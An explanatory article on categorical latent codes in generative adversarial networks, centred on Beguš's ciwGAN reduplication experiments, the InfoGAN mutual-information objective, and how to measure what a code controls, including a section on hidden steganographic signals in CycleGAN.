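# Categorical latent codes in generative adversarial networks: testing whether they control structured output, and what that control shows about the network

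## What a categorical code is and what it is supposed to show

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two neural networks train against each other until one can produce new data, such as images or sound recordings, that resemble real examples. That network starts from a list of numbers, most of them random. In some GANs, a few of those numbers form a categorical code, which takes only the values 0 and 1 during training. Another network has to recover the code from the output. After training, researchers set the code by hand, observe how the output changes, and draw conclusions about what the network has learned.

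In *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), the linguist Gašper Beguš applied this method to reduplication, the copying of all or part of a word to form another word, usually with some added meaning. For example, "pula" can become "pula-pula" or "pupula". He trained a GAN on recordings of constructed words such as "pala" and partly doubled words such as "papala". The recordings were unlabeled, and nothing paired "pala" with "papala". The code had two variables and two settings. After training, one setting gave doubled words in 60 of 100 outputs and the other in 22 of 100. Changing the setting therefore often, but not reliably, added or removed the repeated syllable. The two settings differed much more sharply when the code values were larger than those used in training.

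### The networks and their inputs

The generator produces the output from a list of latent variables. In the reduplication experiment, it takes 100 variables and produces a sound wave of about one second. A second network, the discriminator, receives both real recordings and generated ones and scores how real each of them is. The generator is trained using those scores and never receives the recordings. Ninety-eight of the 100 latent variables are noise variables, which take random values between -1 and 1 and make the outputs differ from one another. The remaining two are the categorical code. In a one-hot code, exactly one variable is 1 and the others are 0, so five variables distinguish five classes. In a binary code, any combination of zeros and ones may occur, so three variables distinguish eight classes. A third network, the Q-network, receives only the generated output and estimates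 which code went into the generator. Training adjusts both the Q-network and the generator to make this estimate more accurate, which leads the generator to produce measurably different outputs for different codes.

The idea of a code that a network must be able to recover comes from image generation. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *InfoGAN* because an ordinary generator can produce its output without using a code, and may combine its noise variables so that no single one corresponds to anything a person would recognise. When they gave a code to an ordinary GAN trained on handwritten digits, changing the code had no clear meaning. Beguš (2020) applied the idea to sound in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* with two designs, ciwGAN, which has a one-hot code, and fiwGAN, which has a binary one. The reduplication experiment used ciwGAN.

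Researchers do not specify what the code should stand for. Beguš acknowledges that the generator could in principle tie it to any acoustic property. When the data consist of words, he expects the code to stand for whole words, because other properties would be harder for the Q-network to recover. This expectation is reasonable but may not hold, so researchers have to establish after training what the code stands for.

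### Why a repeated syllable is a hard test

Reduplication is a structured feature in the sense that it is a relation between two parts of the output. The first syllable has to match the second, whatever the second is, while a syllable can be loud or high-pitched by itself. A network cannot get reduplication right for new words by joining memorised pieces.

Beguš explains the difference with a learner who has heard "pala" and "papala", "tala" and "tatala", and now has to double a new word, "kala". A learner who has grasped the pattern answers "kakala". Another learner may have concluded only that speakers sometimes add "pa" or "ta" to the start of a word, and would answer "pakala" or "takala". If the second learner has also memorised which beginning goes with which word, the two learners give the same answers for words they have heard and differ only on the new one.

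Copying a syllable is harder in recorded speech than the spelling suggests, because the copy and the original sound different. The speaker in Beguš's recordings stressed the original syllable and not the copy, so in "papala" the first "a" is short and weak, and the first "p" lacks the puff of air that follows the second. Repeating the same stretch of sound would therefore give the wrong result. The two syllables must contain the same categories of speech sound, while their acoustic details differ in a regular way.

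### The dispute over rules

Beguš chose reduplication because of an argument that began in developmental psychology. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes the experiment behind it. Marcus and colleagues (1999) played seven-month-old infants three-syllable sequences with one pattern, such as ABA ("li na li", "ga ti ga"), then tested them on sequences of entirely new syllables that either followed the pattern ("wo fe wo") or broke it ("wo fe fe"). The infants attended longer to the sequences that broke it. They could not have relied on how often one syllable follows another, because they had never heard the test syllables. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". The researchers also trained a simple recurrent network, a small network that processes a sequence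 one item at a time, on the same material. It did poorly on the new syllables, which they attributed to the lack of variables and symbolic operations in such networks.

Altmann and Dienes replied that the conclusion was premature, because a popular type of network had distinguished the two kinds of test sequence in their own simulations. Other replies followed. In their overview, Alhama and Zuidema list ten later network models, three of which have a built-in repetition detector, and judge that what a model needs in order to generalise is still an open question after twenty years. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) turns the sceptics' informal argument into a proof that, under stated conditions on the algorithm and the training data, a learner cannot extend an identity rule to new items. The result covers feed-forward networks, in which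 information passes from input to output without loops, however many layers they have. The conditions matter for the GAN experiments because Beguš tested reduplication on words beginning with "s", which did occur in his training data, though only in their plain form. His network therefore had more to go on than the infants, who heard wholly new syllables.

The evidence from infants has since become doubtful. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original sounds and procedure, and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories and reported strong statistical evidence of no effect. It is a conceptual replication, so it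 does not copy every detail of the original, but neither the infants' age nor the testing method made a difference. It is now hard to maintain that networks fail at something seven-month-olds are known to do. The computational question remains, because "kakala" and "pakala" still distinguish copying from recombination, and because *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* cites artificial-language experiments in which people extend identity rules to new items.

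Most earlier models of reduplication took letters or lists of phonetic features as input, and many learned from pairs of plain and doubled words. Beguš trained his network on raw sound without such pairs, which is closer to what a child hears. He describes the outcome as close to what researchers would count as symbolic computation or algebraic rules. That description can be read as several different claims, and the experiment supports some of them more than others.

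### Control, encoding and mechanism

The weakest claim is that changing the code changes the feature. To support it, researchers generate many outputs at each setting of the code and compare them. Chen and colleagues did this with handwritten digits and a ten-way code, and found that changing the code switched the digit most of the time. When they matched each of the code's ten classes to a digit and used the code to sort images, the error rate was 5 per cent. Results like these show how the output depends on the code, but not what happens inside the network. Chen and colleagues note that much research on generative models rests on a belief that the ability to produce data entails some form of understanding, but that it is easy to construct a perfect generative model with arbitrarily bad internal representations.

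Encoding is a stronger claim: the code stands for the feature itself, not for something that accompanies it. In Beguš's training data, every doubled word had three syllables and every plain word had two, so a code for "long word" would produce the same counts as a code for "doubled word". To support the encoding claim, Beguš also moved the code in small steps from one setting to the other while keeping all the noise variables fixed, and repeated this for 100 different sets of noise values. The output changed from plain to doubled in 45 of them, and in about 25 of those the word otherwise stayed the same, as when "daji" became "dadaji". This is good evidence against a random association between plain and doubled words, which was the alternative he had in mind. It is weaker evidence against the "long word" reading, because a generator that had learned to make realistic long words from these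 recordings would double the first syllable anyway. Training data that included some long words without doubling would help to separate the two readings.

Mistaking a correlate for the feature is a practical risk. English vowels become nasal only before nasal consonants, as in "ban", whereas French has nasal vowels that occur independently. Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, trained one ciwGAN on each language and searched the noise variables, not the categorical code, for those related to nasality. In the English network, manually changing the two variables with the strongest statistical association with nasal vowels mainly affected the consonant and left the vowels unchanged. In the French network, they found variables that controlled nasal vowels, but only in combination. Chen and Elsner conclude that their results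 qualify Beguš's earlier claim that single latent variables correspond to identifiable features of speech.

The strongest claim is that the network computes the feature by a particular internal mechanism, which the researcher can state. Evidence for such a claim has to come from the network's weights and intermediate values. Beguš, Lu and Wang (2023) provide an example in *Basic syntax from speech*. Their generators were trained on recordings of single words, yet often produced two words in a row when the researchers set code variables to negative numbers, which never occur in training. The researchers traced this to the generator's first layer, where some connections have negative weights. These weights normally suppress activity, but a negative input multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive value, which may set off a second word. Other researchers can check this explanation, but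 it is incomplete, since Beguš and colleagues report that double words occur with positive code values too. The reduplication study proposes no such mechanism. All four of its tests examine outputs, so they don't show how the generator makes one syllable match another.

Researchers have used the word "interpretable" for all three claims. Chen and colleagues call a representation interpretable if varying one latent factor produces one kind of visible change, which is control. Beguš uses "interpretability" for discovering the value that underlies each latent code, which is encoding. Beguš and colleagues write of "internal interpretability" when they discuss their proposed mechanism. Readers therefore have to look at the tests to know which claim is meant.

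### Where researchers use the method

Chen and colleagues applied categorical codes, often together with continuous codes, to pictures of digits, chairs, house numbers and celebrity faces. Work on speech began with single English words, where the code is supposed to select the word, and went on to reduplication and sequences of words. Researchers have also trained such a network on the click patterns of sperm whales. Nobody knows beforehand which features matter to the whales, so researchers use the code to suggest candidates.

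By 2025, diffusion models, which turn noise into an output over many small steps, and transformers, which predict an output piece by piece, had largely replaced GANs for generating images and speech. Research on codes in GANs has continued on a small scale. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (2025), for example, compares the latent variables of a ciwGAN by their weights instead of by the outputs they produce. The generator is convenient for this kind of study because it turns one short list of numbers into a finished output in a single pass, and a researcher can change any number while keeping the rest fixed.

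## Designing the data and training the network

Researchers choose the recordings and the number of classes before training, and they decide when to stop it. What the code represents depends on these choices and on the training objective, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes.

### The reduplication recordings

For the reduplication experiment, Beguš recorded one female speaker of American English reading constructed words in a sound-attenuated booth. The training set has 996 recordings of single words. Each plain word has the form consonant-vowel-consonant-vowel, and its doubled version repeats the first consonant and vowel. Most words begin with p, t, k, b, d, g, v, m or n, and for each of these the set has two recordings of the plain word and two of the doubled one.

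The 27 words beginning with "s" occur only in plain form. Beguš included 132 recordings of them, four or five of nearly every word, to give the sound more weight in the data. He deliberately left out doubled forms such as "sasala" so that, after training, he could set the latent variables for both an "s" and a doubled syllable and test whether the generator produced such forms.

The gap is useful only if nothing else in the data comes close to filling it. Beguš chose "s" because its hiss is prominent and unlike the other sounds that begin his words. He used no "f", "sh" or "th", and kept "v" because he judged it acoustically different enough. He also removed words beginning with "ti", "tu" and "ki", because the puff of air after the consonant resembles an "s", so a doubled word like "titila" could have served as a near-example of a doubled "s" word. The cognitive scientist Iris Berent sets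 a stricter standard, requiring a learner to extend the pattern to sounds missing from the data altogether. Beguš replies that it is hard to get these models to produce such a sound at all, and that even people in comparable experiments hear the new sound in the prompt.

The gap makes the test harder in one respect. Words with other first consonants are doubled in half of their recordings, but "s" words are never doubled. A generator that reproduced these proportions exactly would never double an "s" word, and the discriminator pushes the generator toward them. A doubled "s" word in the output would therefore break a pattern in the training data, as well as being a form the data don't contain.

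Using a single speaker in the reduplication set also means that the code can't stand for a type of voice. A code could in principle do so in Beguš's experiments with English words, which used recordings from TIMIT, a speech corpus with more than 600 speakers.

### Scoring realism

In the original GAN, the discriminator classifies each input as real or generated. Once it does this very well, its verdict barely changes when the output changes slightly, and the generator gets little indication of how to improve. CiwGAN and fiwGAN use a later design, the Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives every input a score on an open scale. The value function is

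$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}[D(G(z))]$$

Here $x$ is a real recording from the distribution of recordings $P_X$, $z$ is a list of latent variables from the random distribution $P_Z$, $G(z)$ is the sound wave that the generator makes from $z$, $D$ is the discriminator's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The value function is the average score of real recordings minus the average score of generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen this difference and the generator to narrow it.

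Without a constraint, the discriminator could indefinitely increase the difference between its average scores for real and generated data by scaling up all its scores. The Wasserstein design therefore requires the scores of any two inputs to differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, a condition called 1-Lipschitz. Under this condition, the largest possible difference between the average scores equals the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated data. Informally, this is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

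Early versions enforced the condition by clipping every weight in the discriminator to a fixed range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping produced overly simple discriminators, and replaced it with a penalty:

$$\lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}}D(\hat{x})\rVert_2-1)^2\big],\qquad \hat{x}=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)G(z)$$

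The expression $\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}}D(\hat{x})\rVert_2$ measures how steeply the score changes around the point $\hat{x}$, and the penalty grows as this steepness moves away from 1 in either direction. Because no one can check the steepness everywhere, Gulrajani and colleagues check it at random points on straight lines between a real and a generated example, with $\epsilon$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They use these lines because an ideal discriminator has a steepness of exactly 1 along lines that join matched pairs. They set the weight $\lambda_p$ to 10, as does Beguš. The penalty made training much more dependable. Of 200 randomly chosen network designs for small images, 147 reached a moderate quality threshold only with the new method, and none reached it only with the standard GAN objective.

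### Adding the code to the objective

Nothing in the value function gives the generator a reason to use the code $c$. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for mutual information, which measures how much the output, now written $G(z,c)$, reveals about the code:

$$I(c;G(z,c))=H(c)-H(c\mid G(z,c))$$

$H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, the uncertainty about its value before seeing the output. With $n$ equally likely classes, it is $\ln n$, or about 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. $H(c\mid G(z,c))$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output. If the output always identifies the code, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the mutual information equals $H(c)$. If the output is unrelated to the code, the mutual information is zero.

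The difficulty is that the remaining uncertainty depends on $P(c\mid x)$, the true probability of each code setting given an output $x$. Computing it would mean working out which of all possible inputs could have led to $x$. Chen and colleagues replace it with an estimate $Q(c\mid x)$, which the Q-network supplies, and show that the result can never exceed the true mutual information:

$$\begin{aligned}
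I(c;G(z,c))&=H(c)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim P(c\mid x)}[\log P(c'\mid x)]\\
&=H(c)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x))+\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim P(c\mid x)}[\log Q(c'\mid x)]\big]\\
&\ge H(c)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim P(c\mid x)}[\log Q(c'\mid x)]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of the remaining uncertainty, where $c'$ is a code setting drawn from the true probabilities. The second line splits $\log P$ into $\log Q$ and the difference between the two. The average of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which measures how far the estimate is from the truth and is never negative. Leaving it out therefore cannot increase the total, which gives the third line.

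The third line still asks for settings $c'$ drawn from the unknown $P(c\mid x)$. A short lemma removes this obstacle. Suppose one draws a code $c$, generates an output $x$ from it, and then draws $c'$ from the true probabilities given $x$. The pair of $x$ and $c'$ follows the same distribution as the pair of $x$ and $c$, so the code that went into the generator can take the place of $c'$:

$$L_I(G,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c),\,x\sim G(z,c)}[\log Q(c\mid x)]+H(c)\;\le\; I(c;G(z,c))$$

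A computer can estimate every part of this by generating outputs and checking the Q-network's answers. The complete objective, with the gradient penalty left out for brevity, is

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\;V(D,G)-\lambda_I L_I(G,Q)$$

The weight $\lambda_I$ sets how much the code matters relative to realism. Chen and colleagues found that a value of 1 is enough for discrete codes.

The third line drops a divergence, so $L_I$ can be low either because the output reveals little about the code or because the Q-network is bad at reading it. A value close to $H(c)$ means that the output reveals nearly everything about the code. For handwritten digits and a ten-class code, $L_I$ rose quickly to about 2.30, the maximum. The ordinary GAN that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison had little mutual information between code and output.

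### Cross-entropy for one-hot and binary codes

Since researchers fix how often each code setting occurs, $H(c)$ is constant, and increasing $L_I$ means decreasing the average of $-\log Q(c\mid x)$. This average is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks that sort inputs into classes. The mutual-information term is therefore an ordinary classification task, but no one has to label the data because the training program generates the codes.

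In ciwGAN, the last layer of the Q-network outputs one number per class, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss for one output is $-\log q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability the Q-network gives to the class that was switched on. In the reduplication network, which has two classes, a probability of 0.5 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.69 and a bound of zero. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a bound of 0.59, out of a maximum of 0.69.

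In fiwGAN, several variables may be on at once, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. A sigmoid function turns each number into a separate probability $q_i$ that variable $i$ is on, and the loss adds up the variables:

$$-\sum_i\big[c_i\log q_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

Beguš introduced the binary code so that each variable could act as a feature that several words share.

### One round of training

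Beguš's code repository *fiwGAN ciwGAN* (2020) defines the three networks. The generator first expands its 100 latent variables into a grid of 16 time steps with 1,024 values each. Five more layers each make the sequence four times as long, producing the 16,384 values of the finished sound wave. The discriminator works in the opposite direction and reduces the sound to a single score. The Q-network has the same layers as the discriminator but ends in one number for each code variable.

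In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš describes the order of the updates:

1. The discriminator is updated five times, on real and generated sounds. 
2. The generator is updated once, to raise the scores of its outputs.
3. The generator and the Q-network are updated together, to lower the cross-entropy.

Each update uses 64 examples. The discriminator gets five updates because the difference in scores approximates the Wasserstein distance only if the discriminator is close to optimal. The third step, which sets this design apart from an ordinary GAN, changes the generator's weights so that its outputs become easier to classify, whether or not this makes them more realistic.

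In most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Q-network shared all its convolutional layers with the discriminator. Only its final layer was separate, which added almost no computation to training. Beguš separates the two networks so that researchers can study what the Q-network has learned about words without interference from the task of telling real sounds from generated ones. He also wants one network to model the production of speech and another to model its categorisation. He does not consider one drawback of the separation, which is that shared layers would also learn from real recordings, whereas nothing in a separate Q-network's training requires it to learn how real words differ.

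### Choosing the number of classes

Beguš reports that the networks perform best when the number of classes equals the number of different words, so the researcher has to know that number. He calls this one of the model's two supervised aspects; the other is that someone has cut the recordings into single words beforehand. He also trained a fiwGAN on all 6,229 words in TIMIT with a 13-variable code, which allows 8,192 classes. Single words still became associated with particular codes, but some frequent words took up several codes.

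Giving the network as many classes as there are words does not guarantee that each code will produce a different word. When Beguš trained a ciwGAN with five classes on five words, one code setting produced "rag" in 98 of 100 outputs midway through training. Another produced "water" most often, but a different setting produced "water" more reliably. Beguš therefore assigned the less reliable setting to "oily", which made up about a quarter of its outputs, because no other setting produced "oily" as often. This rule is sensible, and further training did make "oily" more frequent, but it assumes that each word has its own code.

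The sizes of the classes matter too. In the reduplication set, 432 of the 996 recordings (43 per cent) are doubled. If the two code settings occur equally often, as in Chen and colleagues' design, a generator that reserves one setting for each class will produce 50 per cent doubled words. To match the data, it could at best give only plain words at one setting and about 87 per cent doubled words at the other. Of the trained network's 200 outputs at the two training settings, 82 (41 per cent) were doubled, which is close to the proportion in the data.

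### Deciding when to stop

GAN training has no natural end point, so researchers use their judgement to decide when to stop. Beguš trained the reduplication network for 15,920 rounds, in which the discriminator went through the recordings about 5,114 times. He admits that the exact number of rounds is somewhat arbitrary. The output had to resemble speech closely enough for acoustic analysis, and training had to end before the generator merely reproduced the recordings. He notes that such copying is rare in GANs, and considers outputs that depart from the training data the best evidence that it hasn't happened.

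He examined the five-word network's outputs after 8,011 training rounds and again after 19,244. He considers a partly trained network more informative than a fully trained one because he wants to model how children acquire language. This is a fair reason, but percentages such as 60 and 22 therefore describe one moment in training. Reporting several moments, as he does for the five words, shows whether an association between code and feature is stable or still forming.

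### What the objective rewards

The cross-entropy falls when the Q-network correctly identifies the code from the generator's output. Training therefore gives the code some control over the output, and we should expect to find it if the Q-network has learned its task. The informative result is which property the code controls, because the objective has no term for reduplication, words or any other feature.

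Beguš argues that, given two classes and these recordings, the "most informative" choice is to use one class for plain words and the other for doubled words. But any property that divides the outputs in half and that the Q-network can identify without error reaches the same maximum of 0.69. Doubling on its own would score slightly lower, because fewer than half of the recordings are doubled. A better argument for his expectation is that doubling is easy to learn. A third syllable changes a large part of the sound wave, and the generator already has to produce both plain and doubled words to satisfy the discriminator, so linking the code to that difference requires little extra learning.

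Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) argue in *Where and What?* that, for images, methods that reward informative or statistically independent codes have many equally good solutions, and that these methods do not favour the interpretable ones. In their example, one continuous variable controls the colour of a wall and another controls the colour of a floor. If the two axes are rotated, each variable changes both colours, but the variables remain independent and the value of the objective stays the same.

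Binary codes have a similar problem. Suppose four words differ in whether they begin with "s" and whether they end with "t". One code variable could represent beginning with "s" and the other ending with "t". The second variable could instead be on whenever a word has exactly one of the two properties. The Q-network can recover both variables in either case, so the bound has the same value. The objective therefore allows the variables of a fiwGAN to act as phonetic features but does not require it.

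Labels would remove much of this freedom. *Generative Adversarial Image Synthesis with Decision Tree Latent Controller* (Kaneko, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) uses either of two objectives for the top level of a hierarchical code. Without labels, it uses Chen and colleagues' term, which trains $Q$ only on generated images. With labels, it adds a second term that trains $Q$ to give the right class for real images. This specifies which feature the code should represent, but it also limits the code to what someone has labelled. The unlabelled version still learned sensible categories from simple data. When it was trained on handwritten fours and fives, the top level of the code separated the two digits. Codes therefore often represent features that people would choose, but because of the data and the networks rather than the objective.

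The counts for reduplication suggest that the code carried information about more than reduplication. A listener who guessed the code setting from whether the word was doubled would be right for 138 of the 200 outputs, or 69 per cent. The mutual information is about 0.08 nats, out of a possible 0.69. If the Q-network recovered the code much more reliably than that, it must have used other differences between the outputs. These could be ordinary properties of speech that nobody counted, or differences that people do not notice.

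### Private signals

A generator could in principle mark its output with a pattern that depends on the code, such as a faint high-pitched sound. This would satisfy the objective if the Q-network detected the pattern and the discriminator did not. Listeners would hear little or no effect from the code, or would hear it change a real feature that accounts for only part of the information the Q-network uses.

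CycleGAN, an image translation method, trains two networks together, for example one that turns aerial photographs into maps and one that turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators check that the results look realistic, and another loss penalizes any change in a photograph that is turned into a map and back. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained such a model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The reconstructed photographs included details that the generated maps did not appear to contain, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. When they increased the local contrast of the generated maps, variation appeared in areas that had looked uniform.

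Chu and colleagues then altered the maps to find where the information was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained pattern and not in the visible map. Both networks contributed to this. The second network grew more sensitive to faint patterns during training, so that ever smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues warn that any loss that passes one network's output through another can have such effects, including in GANs.

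Later work found the same behaviour in other models. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) describes a street scene in which CycleGAN wrongly labelled a car as building and tree, yet restored the car perfectly from those labels. The paper suggests that the discriminator misses the hidden pattern because it never receives a real and a generated version of the same content. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses the effect by separating the hidden information from the rest to detect content that has no counterpart in the other kind of image, and so avoid inventing objects.

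ciwGAN closely resembles CycleGAN in structure. Its generator corresponds to the network that makes the map, its Q-network corresponds to the one that restores the photograph, and in both systems the two networks are trained together. However, ciwGAN has less need to hide information. A map doesn't normally show the dots on a roof, so CycleGAN can meet its objective only by hiding them, whereas a spoken word can easily express a two-way distinction openly. But a two-way distinction is also far easier to hide than a photograph.

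In one experiment, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced one computer-generated actor with another in images where each pose had an exact counterpart, so the model had no surplus information to hide. The original CycleGAN was still highly sensitive to noise, with a score of 6.5. When they added a discriminator that compared each image with its reconstruction, the score fell to 2.4 and the translation error fell from 32.5 to 23.6. These results suggest that networks may use hidden patterns even when they do not need them, though sensitivity to noise is only indirect evidence of hiding.

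Their remedies suggest tests for categorical codes. Researchers could add faint noise to the generated sounds, or compress them, and check whether the Q-network still recovers the code. They could also add the noise during training, before the sound reaches the Q-network, which would make a faint mark useless. They could also test whether the code can be read from real recordings, which contain no mark from the generator. Noise and compression would not expose every signal. A generator could also mark the code by starting the word a few milliseconds later or by making a vowel slightly longer. Such a mark would survive noise, and a listener who notes only whether a syllable is doubled would miss it.

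## Measuring the code's effect on the output

Researchers test what a code does by generating outputs at each of its settings, labelling them, and comparing the labels. This procedure is structured like a randomised trial and measures how strongly the code affects a feature. A further calculation shows how much of the code's information that feature leaves unexplained.

### The generator as a randomised trial

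A noise vector is one draw of all the noise variables, which is 98 numbers in the reduplication network. The researcher draws many noise vectors, generates an output from each under every code setting, and labels each output by whether it has the feature being studied. The noise vectors correspond to the patients in a drug trial, the code setting to the treatment, and the label to the outcome. In *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) make this comparison for a network trained on sperm whale calls. They measure the code's influence by the average treatment effect, a standard quantity in medical and social research.

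Let $Y(z,c)$ be 1 if the output from noise vector $z$ and code $c$ has the feature, and 0 if it does not. For the two settings of the reduplication code, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}_z\big[Y(z,[0,1])-Y(z,[1,0])\big]$$

With a yes-or-no label, this is the proportion of outputs with the feature at one setting minus the proportion at the other.

An experimenter can measure the code's effect on each noise vector's output directly. The generator always returns the same output for the same input, so the experimenter can run each noise vector under every setting of the code and compare the outputs. Beguš and colleagues did this with 2,500 noise vectors. Medical researchers cannot make the same comparison, because no one can observe the same patient at the same time with and without a drug, a difficulty known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. They also have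 to assign the drug at random, because patients who take it may otherwise differ from those who do not. Here the experimenter sets the code, so nothing about a noise vector can influence which setting it receives. The remaining uncertainty is whether the sampled vectors represent all the others, and a larger sample reduces it.

The trial can easily show that the code causes a change in the label, but it does not identify the property through which the code does so. A code for word length, for example, would also change the number of doubled words. The effect on one label also does not show what else changed in the output, which must be measured separately.

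### Doubling at the training values

In Beguš's experiment, 22 of 100 outputs were doubled with the code at [1,0] and 60 of 100 at [0,1], an average treatment effect of 38 percentage points. If the two sets of outputs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 51 points, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is known only roughly.

Beguš reports an odds ratio of 5.27. The odds of a doubled word are 60 to 40, or 1.5, at the first setting and 22 to 78, or 0.28, at the second, so their ratio is about 5.3. The small discrepancy probably comes from Fisher's exact test, which estimates the ratio slightly differently. Doubled words were only 2.7 times as frequent at the first setting as at the second, though an odds ratio of five is easy to misread as "five times as many".

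Opposite effects on different noise vectors can also partly cancel in an average. If Beguš used the same 100 vectors for both settings, which he does not state, a difference of 38 could mean that 38 vectors switched from plain to doubled and none switched the other way, or that 60 switched to doubled and 22 to plain. His test with gradually changing codes makes large opposite effects unlikely, because the output changed from plain to doubled for 45 of 100 vectors and did not change for the other 55. For those 55, the noise variables determined whether the word was doubled, and the code made no difference.

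### How much of the code the label explains

The mutual information of about 0.08 nats between code and label follows from these counts. It is easier to judge in bits, because a code with two equally likely settings carries exactly 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Let $R$ be the label "doubled" or "plain". Across both settings, 82 of 200 outputs are doubled, so

$$\begin{aligned}
H(R)&=h(0.41)=0.977\\
H(R\mid c)&=\tfrac12\,[h(0.22)+h(0.60)]=\tfrac12\,(0.760+0.971)=0.866\\
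I(c;R)&=0.977-0.866=0.111\text{ bit}
\end{aligned}$$

where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Knowing whether a word is doubled supplies about 11 per cent of the information in the code.

The Q-network receives the whole sound, not only the label. Because the label is itself a property of the sound $x$, the information splits into two parts:

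$$I(c;x)=I(c;R)+I(c;x\mid R)$$

The second part is whatever the sound reveals about the code beyond the fact that the word is doubled or plain. Its size depends on how well the Q-network recovers the code. If the Q-network is right with probability $a$, the sound must carry at least $1-h(a)$ bits about the code, by a result called Fano's inequality. Subtracting the 0.11 bit for doubling gives a minimum for everything else:

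| Q-network's accuracy | Least information in the sound | Least information beyond doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.11 bit | none |
| 80% | 0.28 bit | 0.17 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bit | 0.42 bit |
| 95% | 0.71 bit | 0.60 bit |
| 99% | 0.92 bit | 0.81 bit |

A listener who guessed the code from doubling alone would be right 69 per cent of the time. If the Q-network did much better than that, most of the code's effect on the output was something other than adding or removing a syllable. If it did no better, the network had not learned to use its code very well by the time Beguš stopped training.

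Beguš does not report the Q-network's accuracy for this model, and his later Q-network studies with a colleague used other networks, trained on English words. But he published the generated data and saved versions of the networks, so other researchers could measure the accuracy by generating a few thousand outputs and counting how often the Q-network identifies the code correctly.

High accuracy could still be compatible with the claim that the code encodes doubling, because a yes-or-no label discards detail. The code might also affect how long or how loud the copied syllable is, and the Q-network could use these differences even between two words that a listener labels "doubled". Measuring the first syllable's length and loudness at each code setting would show whether the extra information concerns doubling or something unrelated, such as pitch, the choice of consonant or a private signal.

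### Matching codes to words

When there are more than two classes, researchers also have to decide which setting goes with which feature. Beguš trained his five-word ciwGAN on 3,205 recordings of "suit", "year", "water", "oily" and "rag", with between 630 and 650 of each. After 8,011 training rounds he generated 100 outputs for each setting from the same 100 noise vectors. He set the active code variable to 2 instead of 1 to bring out its effect. The labels were:

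| Active variable | suit | year | water | oily | rag | other | Word assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 72 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | suit |
| second | 12 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | year |
| third | 0 | 0 | 84 | 10 | 0 | 6 | water |
| fourth | 0 | 0 | 61 | 26 | 0 | 13 | oily |
| fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 | rag |

The fifth variable clearly belongs to "rag". The fourth is doubtful, because Beguš assigned it to "oily" although it produced "water" 61 times and "oily" only 26 times. The table gives some support for the assignment, since the network produced "oily" only 36 times in total and the fourth variable was active in 26 of those cases. An output of "oily" is therefore good evidence that the fourth variable was active, even though activating that variable does not reliably produce "oily".

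The errors also have a pattern. "Suit" and "year" were confused only with each other, as were "water" and "oily". Beguš traces the first confusion to four recordings of "year" that begin with a "sh"-like sound. A code setting may therefore represent a group of similar-sounding words before it represents a single word.

To test the association between code and word, Beguš compared a statistical model that predicts the word from the code with one that ignores the code. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, $\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$, where $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the labels and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. A lower value is better. The model without the code scored 1,707.1 and the model with the code 674.7, so the words certainly depend on the code. The same figures yield the mutual information. Removing the $2k$ terms and dividing the difference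 by twice the number of outputs gives

$$I(c;\text{word})\approx\frac{(1707.1-10)-(674.7-50)}{2\times 500}=1.07\text{ nats}=1.55\text{ bits}$$

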